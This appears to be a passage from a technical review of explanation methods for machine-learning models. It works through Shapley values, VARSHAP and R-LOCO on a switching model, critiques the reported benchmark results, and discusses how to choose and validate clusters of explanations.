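Consider what happens when $x_1$ is revealed. If $x_6$ is already known, the first rule certainly applies and the expected prediction changes by $x_1$. If $x_6$ is still unknown, the first rule has a probability of one half, so the change is $0.5\,x_1$. The same reasoning for $x_3$ gives a change of 0 if $x_6$ is known and $0.5\,x_3$ if it isn't. In a random order, $X_6$ comes before any other given input half of the time, so

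$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\,x_1+\tfrac12\,(0.5\,x_1)=0.75\,x_1,\qquad \phi_3=\tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12\,(0.5\,x_3)=0.25\,x_3 .$$

By symmetry, $X_2$ gets $0.75\,x_2$ and $X_4$ gets $0.25\,x_4$. Revealing $x_6$ replaces the mixture of two rules with the first rule, so $X_6$ gets $0.25\,(x_1+x_2-x_3-x_4)$. The Shapley values add up to $x_1+x_2$, as they should. But with $x_1=0.2$, $x_2=0.5$, $x_3=0.8$ and $x_4=0.1$, $X_3$ gets 0.20 even though the model didn't use it, which is more than the 0.15 for $X_1$, which the model did use.

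$X_3$ gets credit because of other cases, those in which $X_6$ is above 0. If those cases made up 90 percent of the data instead of half, $\phi_3$ would rise to $0.45\,x_3$ and $\phi_1$ would fall to $0.55\,x_1$, even though this case and the model stayed the same. A local method, which explains one prediction, can therefore still depend on the distribution of the whole dataset.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. Shapley values divide the difference between this prediction and the average one, and before anyone knows $x_6$, a high $x_3$ is a reason to expect a high output. The value for $X_6$ then includes an amount that cancels the credit to $X_3$ and $X_4$. The 0.20 will still mislead someone who wants to know what would change this prediction.

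*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Shapley formula but varies the inputs only slightly around the case being explained. It scores each input by how much fixing it reduces the variance of the output. If $x_6$ is well below 0, small changes never switch the rule, and $X_3$ gets a score of zero. The size of the score for $X_1$ is then its squared coefficient times the variance of the small changes, so it is the same for every case under the first rule. The score measures how sensitive the prediction is to $X_1$, but not how much the actual value $x_1$ added to the prediction.

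### R-LOCO: giving each case the importance of its group

Amoukou and Brunel's own solution, R-LOCO, starts from a global method and applies it to groups:

1. It trains one model on all the inputs, and another without each input in turn.
2. For each case, it scores input $j$ by how much the error grows when input $j$ is missing.
3. It clusters the cases by these scores, so that cases belong together if the same inputs matter for them.
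4. It averages the scores within each group and gives every member that average as its explanation.
5. It assigns a new case to the group whose members have the most similar input values.

If $X_1$ to $X_6$ in the switching model are spread evenly between −1 and 1, leaving out $X_1$ under the first rule replaces it with its mean of zero. The squared error is then $x_1^2$, which averages 1/3. Leaving out $X_3$ under the same rule changes nothing. The group for the first rule therefore has average scores of (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3), and the group for the second has (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3). The global average over both is (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 0, 1/3), which describes neither rule.

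If a group contains some cases from the other rule, the error is proportional to their share. If they make up 10 percent of the group, $X_3$ would get an importance of 0.033 instead of 0.

The researchers tested the method on the switching model and on two harder ones. One adds squares and square roots, and the other has two switches and products of inputs. They checked what percentage of the inputs that a prediction really used were among the top-ranked ones, leaving out the switch in the first model:

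| Method | Switching model | With curves | With products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| R-LOCO, given the true groups | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| R-LOCO, groups based on input values | 89 | 74 | 65 |
| Same scores averaged over all cases | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shapley values | 41 | 30 | 44 |
| LIME | 53 | 43 | 44 |

The result for Shapley values on the switching model is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. If the scores are $0.75\,x_1$, $0.75\,x_2$, $0.25\,x_3$ and $0.25\,x_4$, ranking them by size should find about 80 percent of the right inputs. The reported 41 percent is about what picking two of the first five inputs at random would give. With Shapley values at 80 percent, R-LOCO would still be ahead, but by much less.

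The experiment also doesn't isolate the benefit of grouping, because it leaves ungrouped scores out of the comparison. In the switching model, the exact score for $X_3$ is zero in every case under the first rule, even before clustering, so ungrouped scores would already identify $X_1$ and $X_2$. Grouping may help by averaging out errors in the trained models. A drawback is that it gives a patient with $x_1=0.01$ and one with $x_1=0.9$ the same importance for $X_1$.

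The researchers tested the methods on real data about diabetes and Californian house prices by setting the highest-ranked inputs to zero and measuring how much the predictions worsened. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the house prices, it did best for the top three inputs and slightly worse than another regional method after that. Averaging Shapley values within clusters did no better than using them individually, which suggests that what is clustered matters more than clustering itself.

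Squared errors have no sign, so different rules can have the same scores. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that outputs $X_2$ if $X_1$ is at least 0 and $-X_2$ otherwise. Both inputs then have a score of $x_2^2$ under either rule, so clustering on these scores can't separate the rules. They propose adding the signed difference between the predictions with and without each input. This doesn't help if $X_2$ is symmetric around zero. A case with $x_2=0.5$ under the negative rule and one with $x_2=-0.5$ under the positive rule both have an output of −0.5 and identical scores, signed and squared. Clustering would separate low predictions from high ones instead of the two rules.

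Another weakness is that step 5, as written, favours small groups, because it adds up a new case's distances to all the members of each group and picks the group with the smallest total. If one group has ten members at a distance of 2 and another has 100 members at a distance of 1, the totals are 20 and 100, so the method picks the smaller group even though it is further away. Using the average distance would fix this.

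R-LOCO needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it could explain an attention model without using its attention weights. The paper doesn't apply it to attention weights and tests it only on tabular data, not sequences.

### How many groups, and whether they are real

Every clustering method needs a rule for choosing the number of groups. *MeLIME* (2020) describes K-LIME, which clusters the data, fits a linear model in each cluster and picks the number of clusters that gives the best linear fits. Ibrahim and colleagues use the silhouette score. If a case has a mean distance of $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. The average over all cases is highest when groups are tight and far apart. For explanations of iris classifications, the average score was 0.65 with two groups, 0.95 with three and 0.78 with four. The three groups matched the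 three species almost perfectly, so summarizing the explanations by class would have shown nearly the same patterns.

The silhouette score can compare a split into two groups with a split into three or four, but it isn't defined for a single group, so it can't show that the data has no distinct groups. Suppose the weight on one input is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across predictions. Splitting the predictions at 0.5 gives two groups with means of 0.25 and 0.75. This split accounts for three quarters of the variance and has a silhouette score of about 0.63, even though the data has no gap.

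Clustering is designed to produce coherent-looking groups, so finding them is weak evidence that the groups are meaningful. Amoukou and Brunel recommend judging groups by how much the importance scores vary within them. In the switching model, this variance was 0.002 for R-LOCO and 0.012 for groups based on input values. But R-LOCO forms its groups from those same scores, so one would expect a lower variance even if the groups meant nothing. Their other check, which is more convincing, was to train a decision tree to predict R-LOCO's groups from the input values. The tree split first on whether $X_6$ was above 0, which is the true boundary between the rules.

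The number of groups had little effect on R-LOCO's accuracy. It found 98 percent of the right inputs on the switching model with two groups and 97 percent with twenty. Extra groups do little harm as long as each has enough cases, all following the same rule, so good accuracy doesn't show that the number of groups matches the number of rules.

Instability in the explanations also carries over to the groups. When Amoukou and Brunel halved the size of the neighbourhood that LIME uses on a credit dataset, 20 percent of the coefficients changed sign. To address this, *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) fits a local model of fuel economy to each of 157 cars, refits the models many times on slightly perturbed data, and groups the cars based on which ones end up together across the refits. This produces three groups, with the number of cylinders informative for the least efficient cars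 and engine displacement for the most efficient ones. Groups that persist across refits are unlikely to be an accident of one fit, but an arbitrary division of evenly spread data could also persist if it always fell in roughly the same place.

Hassid and colleagues replaced every attention map with the average over all inputs. To test whether differences between groups affect the model's performance, one could replace each map with the average of its group, using groups formed on other data. The drop in performance could then be compared with the drops from using a single overall average and from using random groups of the same sizes.
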